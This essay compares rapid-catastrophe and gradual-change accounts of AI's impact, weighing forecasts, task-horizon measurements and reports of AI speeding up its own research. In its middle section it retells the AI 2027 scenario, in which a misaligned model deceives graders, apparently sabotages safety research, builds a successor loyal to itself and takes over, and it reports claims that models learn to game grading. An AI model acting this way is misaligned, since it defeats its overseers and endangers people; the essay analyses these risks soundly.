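# Accounts of how fast and how far AI will change the world, and what organisations do with them

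## What the accounts disagree about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought only a human mind could do, such as writing, translating and programming. People who study or build it disagree about how soon and how much it will change the world. Two essays from April 2025 came to represent the two sides.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a story, with dates, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon surpass people at everything. It has two endings, and in the darker one the AI systems wipe out humanity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but over decades, because organisations and institutions change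 slowly.

### Accounts, forecasts and measurements

Both essays are accounts, or narratives, meaning stories that link present facts about AI to a future by a chain of causes and imply what to do now. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a description, a prediction and a prescription. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that they aim only at accuracy and recommend nothing, but a reader who comes to believe that people may lose control of AI within a few years is unlikely to act as before.

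A forecast is narrower because it puts a probability on a dated event, so that someone can check it later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He usually gives his forecasts as medians, meaning the date by which he thinks an event has a 50% chance of having happened. One of these forecasts is for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its programmers than stop using it. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, but the story in *AI 2027* did not change.

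When *AI 2027* came out, its writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode) for AI as good as the best human experts, but their medians were later, so the story is faster than their median forecasts. The mode and median can be years apart when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the other 47% over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability only passes 50% in 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote up much of the story, told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

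When the AI Futures Project released a new model, several newspapers compared its median results with the group's old modal year and reported that the forecast had moved much later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* compares medians with medians, and shows that Kokotajlo's had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 and Eli Lifland's from 2031 to 2035.

Measurements of what has already happened, such as how many firms pay for a tool or how long a job takes with and without it, are less certain than one would like. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also from Kokotajlo's group, draws on several estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which it thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, staff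 at the AI company Anthropic estimated their own speed-up at about 4, which is probably too high. Kokotajlo settles on a factor of 2.

Still, an account makes enough interim claims to be checked against events. Kokotajlo and his colleagues did this in the same update and concluded that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the speed of their story. They also counted a clear miss. In the story, China merges its AI projects into a national effort in mid-2026, but they saw no sign of that.

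### Pace and severity

Severity and pace are separate questions, so a change can be both catastrophic and gradual. Severity is how much harm the change does, from none to human extinction. Pace covers both how soon the change comes and how quickly it unfolds once it has started.

It is conceivable that an AI catastrophe would be slow. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which one abrupt event destroys or cripples humanity, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken economies and institutions until a modest shock causes collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe people losing their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI gradually replaces them. They argue that this could happen without a sudden leap in what AI can do or a plot by the machines, and they think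 it could end in extinction.

Fast change could also be welcome. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks what would follow from "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that outthinks Nobel laureates in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He doesn't expect the world to change overnight even then, because growing cells and running clinical trials take time. But he does expect biologists to make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years, a prediction that Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* singles out.

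Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is at least as hopeful. In July 2026 he said that "the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses humans, had arrived, and that superintelligent AI would be "hugely positive" (reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). A year earlier, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) argued that people living through very fast change would barely feel that it was fast, because they get used to each new wonder so quickly.

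| | Mild or beneficial | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast (years)** | Amodei: AI packs decades of scientific progress into 5 to 10 years | *AI 2027*: AI automates AI research, surpasses people and may escape their control |
| **Slow (decades)** | Narayanan and Kapoor: AI spreads as electricity did, and people stay in charge | Kulveit and colleagues: people lose their influence step by step, with no takeover |

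The table simplifies some of these accounts. *AI 2027* has a hopeful ending as well as a dark one. Amodei describes what happens if everything goes right, but he thinks most people underestimate the dangers as badly as the benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents, misuse and inequality, which are "mild" only compared with extinction. The fear that AI will remove a large share of office jobs within a few years belongs in the top row but between the columns, because that outcome is much worse than mild and much better than extinction.

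### Capability, adoption and diffusion

Much of the disagreement about pace depends on the differences between capability, adoption and diffusion, which everyday speech tends to blur. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A program that turns a recording of a doctor's appointment into accurate notes has that capability on the day its makers finish it. Adoption is the decision to use the technology, as when a clinic buys the program. Diffusion is the technology's spread through the whole economy, including the reorganisation of work that makes it useful. In this example, clinics across the country would change how long appointments last and what their typists do, and insurers would change what they accept as a record.

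Many people who have access to an AI capability may not use it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of the "thinking" models in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which work through a problem before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of users were using one on any given day.

A general-purpose technology is one that changes many industries and needs further changes in each. Electricity can run refrigerators, lifts and lathes, but people had to invent those machines and wire the buildings.

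Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A phone can already beat the world chess champion, and a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in law, chemistry, salesmanship and military planning. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual conception of superintelligence is incoherent.

In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. Altman wrote in 2025 that researchers using AI to build better AI already had a "larval version" of this.

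The two camps start to disagree at a later stage of AI development than their reputations suggest. In July 2025 Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. The two author teams then wrote a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, and that it counts as a normal technology until it can do virtually everything that top human experts can. They also agree that things would be anything but normal if someone built and deployed a system that capable within ten years.

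One dispute is over how much test scores show about AI's ability to do real work. All the authors thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor don't infer much from that, because a system can fix software faults better than any human under test conditions and still be far from able to do a software engineer's job. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between test scores and real work but considers it smaller, and treats some of the scores as good evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

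The accounts also disagree about what happens once recursive self-improvement begins. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to accelerate sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to run into external limits, such as a shortage of real-world data, that redesigning the AI can't remove. They predict that AI will affect the world slowly even if its capability keeps rising fast, so a run of impressive new models wouldn't prove them wrong; only faster effects would. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

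### Earlier predictions

AI research got its name from an optimistic grant application written in August 1955. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues planned for ten men to spend two months studying how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a summer. The one substantial program running at Dartmouth in 1956 was the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic. According to KubeDojo's *The Summer AI Named Itself*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote it, had brought it with them.

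Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Instead, the field went through two slumps, which researchers call the AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's science funders that the field had delivered little of what it had promised, and governments on both sides of the Atlantic cut their support during the 1970s. A boom in "expert systems", programs that stored specialists' rules of thumb, ended in the second slump in the late 1980s. After about seventy years of research, machines now use language and solve problems once reserved for people.

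Alarm about jobs is not new. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of academics and activists, warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers and automatic machinery would soon produce nearly unlimited goods with fewer and fewer workers, and called for a guaranteed income. A national commission answered in 1966 that machines eliminate jobs but not work. US unemployment fell from about 5% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969.

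In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, and a statistical model extended those judgements to 702. Ten years later, US employers had roughly 20 million more people on their payrolls. That growth is weaker evidence against the estimate than it seems, because Frey and Osborne were estimating what computers could do and said plainly that they weren't predicting how many jobs would go. People repeated the 47% figure without that caveat. A 2016 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked at the separate tasks within each job and estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk.

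Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread, is sceptical of forecasts that human-level AI is close. He says in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* that people around him have been putting it two years away since 2017. But forecasters have also underestimated the pace of progress. Lifland's median forecast for human-level AI was 2060 in 2021. He moved it to 2050 the next year, after AI did far better than he had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and by April 2025 it was 2031, as AI Futures Project records. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 was right about most of the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor point out, and Kokotajlo has conceded, that it was mostly wrong about the social effects.

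### Why organisations cannot wait

A company or a hospital has to commit money and staff before measurements are available, though it might reasonably prefer to ignore these disagreements and wait. A data centre takes years to build, and a law firm that hires a trainee this autumn is betting on what junior lawyers will be worth around 2030.

By February 2026, OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend $600bn on infrastructure by 2030, and each of the biggest cloud companies was spending more than $150bn that year alone (Evans, 2026, *22 February 2026*). Investors were meanwhile selling shares in one industry after another because they feared what AI would do to those industries, while also worrying that the spending on AI would never pay off (Evans, 2026, *15 February 2026*). These two fears rest on different accounts of the future, and investors moved money because of both before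 anyone could check either.

Smaller organisations have less time to think than they had with earlier technologies. Households that took up the internet in the 1990s had waited for computers to get cheaper, and by then people had usually tried it at work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has removed this delay because a new capability reaches everybody at once, so even not using it becomes a decision. They also met people in charge of AI strategy in various industries who agreed with them that technology spreads slowly but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype.

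Acting on an account can also help make it true. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and so ruin it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar effect on skills, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment". A firm that expects AI to do its junior work stops training juniors, and a few years later has nobody but AI to do the work.

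## The case for rapid and catastrophic change

The story in *AI 2027* also starts with a company acting on what it expects of AI. OpenBrain, a fictional American firm that represents whichever real one is ahead, trains its models to be good at AI research above all else. Its managers think whoever automates research first will leave both competitors and China behind, and the rest of the story describes what happens if they are right.

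### The argument step by step

In the scenario, AI automates programming first. In early 2026 OpenBrain's engineers work with a model called Agent-1. By March 2027 its successor Agent-3 is a "superhuman coder", which can do any programming job at the company as well as the best engineer there, only faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo and his co-authors based this date largely on METR's finding that the length of programming tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doublings kept speeding up, AI would by March 2027 be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person years. The forecast therefore depends on the trend continuing and on METR's test tasks being similar enough to the programming that AI companies actually do.

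Someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill AI researchers call research taste. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect it to be harder to automate than programming, because there is less data to learn from and it takes longer to find out whether a choice was good. In their scenario, OpenBrain trains for it anyway by giving its models research problems and rewarding impressive results. By September 2027, a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. This assumes that an AI can learn taste from this sort of practice.

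Once AI does the research, progress speeds up. The scenario measures this with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

| Date in the story | Best model inside OpenBrain | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
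| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

The multiplier applies only to better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress in the scenario. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows no faster than before, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast. Research also speeds up by much less than the labour increases. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times human speed, but they give it only a fourfold speed-up. The acceleration can continue only if each gain in AI ability speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

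Even very fast research can run out of things to discover. Suppose that the cost of training a given model halves every year with human researchers. Research 100 times as fast would halve it every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five or ten times before reaching physical limits. Superintelligence could therefore arrive in December 2027, as it does in the story, only if there is a lot of room for improvement above the human level. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they are unsure about this part of the story, and think it could plausibly go five times slower or faster than they describe.

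The developments described so far could still end well. The scenario turns catastrophic because of misalignment, which means that an AI's goals differ from the ones its makers meant to give it. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at hard tasks and a little to be honest, but its graders can check honesty only where there is a clear right answer. Elsewhere, a convincing falsehood scores as well as the truth. Training leaves Agent-4 wanting to do AI research and gain influence, and it treats its makers' rules as constraints, much as a chief executive treats regulations. For this to happen, training has to give the AI lasting goals of its own, and the researchers have to be unable to see them.

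Kokotajlo and his co-authors concede that there is no consensus about which goals advanced AI would develop. They also concede that a good deal depends on Agent-3 and Agent-4 thinking in long lists of numbers that people can't read. If the first AIs to automate research still thought in mostly honest English, researchers would catch misalignment much more easily, and the story would be more hopeful.

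In *AI 2027*, the last step to catastrophe depends on competition making people override a warning they can't be sure of. OpenBrain's safety team catches Agent-4 when adding noise to its workings makes it better at some of its safety research, as if it had been spending effort on sabotage. But the evidence is circumstantial and China is two months behind, so in the darker ending a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. In the hopeful ending, which starts from the same evidence, people slow down and stay in control.

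### Why slow adoption would not prevent it

Most of this happens before anyone outside OpenBrain can buy its most capable AI. The company keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself, sells a cut-down Agent-3 from July 2027, starts using Agent-5 internally that November and releases it to the public only in mid-2028. In the story, people probably have their last real chance of keeping control in December 2027, months before that release.

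If that is right, it hardly matters that a hospital takes ten years to change how it works. Someone who believes the rapid-and-catastrophic account would expect the economy to look unremarkable right up to the catastrophe, so even accurate figures on how many firms use AI, and on how little it has changed their output, are almost no evidence for or against the account.

The takeover does need some adoption, though. In December 2027 cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress come to rely on Agent-5 for advice, so a government that was slow to trust AI would be harder to take over. The AI also needs factories. In the story it wipes out humanity with biological weapons in 2030, after AI-run industrial zones have spread across the world and begun making millions of robots. Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten that AI would have to automate enough of the economy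 to survive without people before it could safely move against them. Slow diffusion could therefore postpone the catastrophe, but by that stage people would already have lost the ability to prevent it.

### How long a task AI can do

METR's measurements are the best-known evidence for the first step. The group gives AI systems programming tasks and estimates how long a human programmer would need for each. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time. The model behind the original ChatGPT had a horizon of about 30 seconds, as Lee (2026) recounts in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work.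 Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

The recent figures are much less certain than the older ones. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Going from 3 hours to 12 in six months means doubling every three months, which is faster than the trend *AI 2027* started from, while going from 3 hours to 5 would mean doubling every eight months, which is slower than the trend before 2024. The test has too few hard questions to distinguish between these rates. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that the newest models fail.

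A 50% success rate would also be low for an engineer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at that rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would complete tasks that take years at an 80% success rate.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks extrapolating from test scores is misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses figures that OpenAI and Google released in autumn 2026 on how often AI succeeds at the tasks their own researchers give it. He calculates that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. By his account, extrapolating from test scores gives task lengths 30 to 40 times longer, and the curve in *AI 2027* is more than 100 times too high.

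This is a serious problem for anyone who treats METR's chart as a measure of real work. It is less serious for the account as a whole because, as Naam points out, exponential growth closes even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. At one doubling every four months, that takes a little over two years. His more damaging claim is that the real-world horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply, which would mean the gap is widening. But five months is a short period, and researchers may have assigned harder jobs as the agents improved. If growth stays this slow through 2027, the first step of the argument will look much weaker.

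### AI doing AI research

The AI companies now publish figures on the second step, which matters more to the argument than any test. OpenAI published its figures in two reports with the same main title. The later one, *Research acceleration* (November 2026), estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

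Success varied a lot with the type of work. The agents completed 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, 35% of those launching one, and 25% of those writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a similar pattern across broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. In *AI 2027*, programming is the first part of research that AI takes over completely, whereas OpenAI's agents did worst at some kinds of programming.

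OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. Its researchers also credited humans with most of the important ideas, including every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Some people who worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for its successor GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited it with key insights. These recollections from a few people are a small sign that Codex has research taste.

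Some of the more striking numbers measure effort. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), counted 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output per human day. But an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whether or not it produces anything useful. Over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had also needed a person to step in at least once.

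OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is only about seven months after *AI 2027* has its superhuman AI researcher, in August 2027, though OpenAI's need not be superhuman.

The most important evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR produced after Anthropic let it spend 11 weeks going through internal data and interviewing staff. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that scores on an index of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to,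 but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research (Rodriguez explains the estimate in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

Outsiders can't check that last number, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal, saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement where data would matter most to the argument.

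The evidence that remains public can be read in other ways. According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord objects that one of the models came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump, Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, since its speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with theirs than with its own earlier ones. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason and are just the part that Anthropic left in.

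Staff impressions are poor evidence of how much AI speeds up a company's work. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). METR's review of the company's February risk report (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

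Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts reality several months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*, and Rodriguez says much the same. METR measured the pace of overall progress, but the story's multiplier covers only algorithms, so the figures need converting before they can be compared. If algorithms supply half of progress, a doubling of the overall pace corresponds to a multiplier of 3, which the story reaches in January 2027. Ord's 1.4 corresponds to 1.8, which is about where the story would be in late 2026. So on METR's estimate events are a few months ahead of the story, and on Ord's they are roughly on time.

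Anthropic has since said in its stock-market listing documents that it has crossed its own threshold for this danger, which is two years of progress in one year. Rodriguez notes that the company based this claim partly on what it expects of its next models.

### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

Two mathematical results in the autumn made it harder to doubt that AI has the originality that research needs. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that some 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. In November Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196* that the first computer-checkable version of that proof ran to 17.4 million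 lines, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

Generations of the best mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, so the proofs are strong evidence of AI's capability. They are also evidence that tests can understate it. Rodriguez reports that METR noticed AI's scores on mathematics tests had not started rising much faster while it was solving problems of this kind.

These mathematical results are weaker evidence that AI can run a research programme. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and know at once which one worked, without a laboratory or anyone's cooperation. Much AI research is similar in that an experiment ends in a score, but the experiment takes computing time and the score may measure the wrong thing. People also contributed to the mathematics. Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof, and there is a dispute about whether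 OpenAI's fluid-flow result owed something to unpublished work by him and Tristan Buckmaster, which OpenAI denies having seen. A country of geniuses that is brilliant at checkable problems and mediocre at the rest would still change AI research a great deal, but might not set off an explosion.

### Whether research runs into bottlenecks

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data to hold back recursive self-improvement. This shortage arises outside the laboratory. To become good at running a business or treating patients, an AI has to learn from real businesses and patients, and that data accumulates only as fast as the businesses operate and the patients are treated.

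A version of this problem also arises inside the laboratory. If agents did four-fifths of all research work instantly and people did the remaining fifth at the old pace, research would go only five times as fast, however capable the agents became. OpenAI said in its September report that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and that computing power may hold research back more as other obstacles shrink.

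*METR introduces a new metric*, in The Decoder, describes METR's attempt to measure how far AI agents get on open-ended research. METR used a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% took them about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per attempt. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and the others did little or nothing. AI was better value than people only on small budgets, of $3,300 at most. The contest's organiser thought about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle but many were not very original.

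This fits the objection well. Agents were cheap and quick at small improvements but fell behind when budgets and difficulty increased. But METR published the result in July, and the strongest models the laboratories now use are newer than any it tested. When METR looked inside Anthropic in the autumn, it found no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident of this either, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version.

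Kokotajlo replies that he has already accounted for the bottlenecks. In the story, a workforce of 50,000 superb programmers speeds research up only fourfold because it spends most of its effort waiting for something. In August 2026 his group found that it had overlooked the time needed to retrain a model before a new algorithm does any good, and adding this delay made the predicted take-off somewhat slower. The story also has a way to ease the need for data from the outside world, since Agent-3 discovers how to learn from far less of it.

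The two sides disagree mainly about that last step, from AI research to everything else. If an AI that is superb at AI research can work out how to learn other skills from little data and a lot of simulation, limits outside the laboratory won't matter until very late. If it can't, it will probably be superhuman at AI research but still poor at politics and military command. OpenAI's and METR's measurements don't directly address this, because they cover AI research and tasks that are easy to grade. The evidence for the early steps of the argument has become good in the past year, but the case for the last step still rests mostly on reasoning.

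### Why the forecasts moved both ways

During 2025 the group's medians for AI that matches top human experts moved later. Kokotajlo's moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035, and a third forecaster's from 2031 to 2033. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder earlier by more than a year, in an update that the AI Futures Project subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" He moved it slightly earlier again in August.

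The group moved its dates later in large part because it corrected its own work. In July 2025 it revised its forecast, which made the median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, and that December it corrected a mistake in one of the published curves. When it moved its dates earlier again, it was responding more to events, especially signs that AI was speeding up programmers at the AI companies much more than before.

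The simplest version of the August model shows how sensitive the dates are. Kokotajlo assumes that the speed-up from AI, minus one, doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an automated coder. If u is today's speed-up, U the speed-up at which the automated coder arrives and d the doubling time, the wait is

t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

He puts today's speed-up at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. The speed-up minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. A starting speed-up of 1.04, the bottom of METR's range, takes 44 months and gives spring 2030. A starting speed-up of 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, gives spring 2027. The three-year spread comes almost entirely from uncertainty about how useful AI is to programmers today.

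Kokotajlo was struck that two other methods, one using AI companies' revenue and one using METR's time horizons, gave him nearly the same answer. The agreement is less reassuring because he chose the inputs for all three methods, and his group admits that it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing. His co-authors are more cautious. Lifland adds time to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. Brendan Halstead, who joined them for the 2026 updates, lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

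The change in the forecast does not by itself count against the account. Forecasters should revise their estimates when they learn something, and a median that goes from 2028 to 2030 and part of the way back has stayed well inside their original range. Readers who took 2027 as a promise have a better complaint, but the account never depended on the year, because research automation could lead to superintelligence in 2033 as well as in 2027.

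Its supporters should be more worried that the account is becoming hard to refute. Since August the group has stated its forecasts on the condition that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down. Forecasting this is sensible, and it helps people decide whether to slow down. But if the automated coder fails to arrive in 2028, supporters can blame whatever caution the companies showed in the meantime.

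The group's grading of its own predictions helps somewhat. Lifland and Kokotajlo published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February 2026, and in August they revised the grades, putting progress at 70–90% of the story's speed, as mentioned above. If events continued at 75% of that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Their predictions were about right on how far Chinese models trail American ones. They were wrong about how well the leading companies would have secured themselves against hackers and insiders, and about how prominent AI would be in public opinion by now, which they call their biggest error.

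These grades are good, and the group deserves credit for giving itself bad ones where they were warranted. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors said in the original text that their predictions up to the end of 2026 rest mainly on extending existing trends, and that everything after that is much less certain. The grades so far therefore cover the easier predictions, and no one can yet grade the later ones that make the account alarming.

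### Who else holds it

METR's report on Anthropic changed the views of several people who follow the question closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He now says he was seriously wrong and that the report makes superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three, and thinks AI would probably take over if they did. Rodriguez reports both statements.

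These five people's views are not independent. Greenblatt co-wrote the AI Futures Project's July 2026 plan for avoiding catastrophe, and Kokotajlo relied partly on Greenblatt's estimates in the August forecast. People in this small circle read the same documents and defer to one another, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five separate investigations would be.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, has similar fears. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. His reason is close to the misalignment step in *AI 2027*. Training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and he thinks they are learning to game the grading.

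That September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made a narrower claim. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he personally estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, and judged current models to be low-risk. Christiano's claim has a much shorter deadline and is about people losing control, which they might survive, so one can consistently accept either claim and reject the other.

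Some people building AI systems now want to go more slowly. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The Indian Express reports that Amodei made a similar appeal that month, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, but that President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

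## The case for gradual change

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does good and harm when people use it, not when a company trains it, so they don't treat slowing AI companies down as a priority. A better model changes the economy only after many further steps, and people can steer, delay or refuse at each one. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI will take decades to change the world because they expect these steps to be slow.

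### Four stages and what slows them

AI moves from invention through innovation and adoption to diffusion. Invention means finding new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and innovation means turning those methods into products. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay list what slows each stage and how one could measure its progress.

| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure it |
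|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | Test scores |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Products have to be reliable as well as capable | Trials with working professionals |
| Adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Learning to use the tool, and safety | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each person | Reorganising work, changing laws and norms | Economic statistics |

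Narayanan and Kapoor's case for gradual change relies least on the limits to how fast new AI methods are invented. They say AI researchers follow fashions and for decades neglected neural networks, which underlie all of today's leading systems. They cite an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But they think change would be gradual even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

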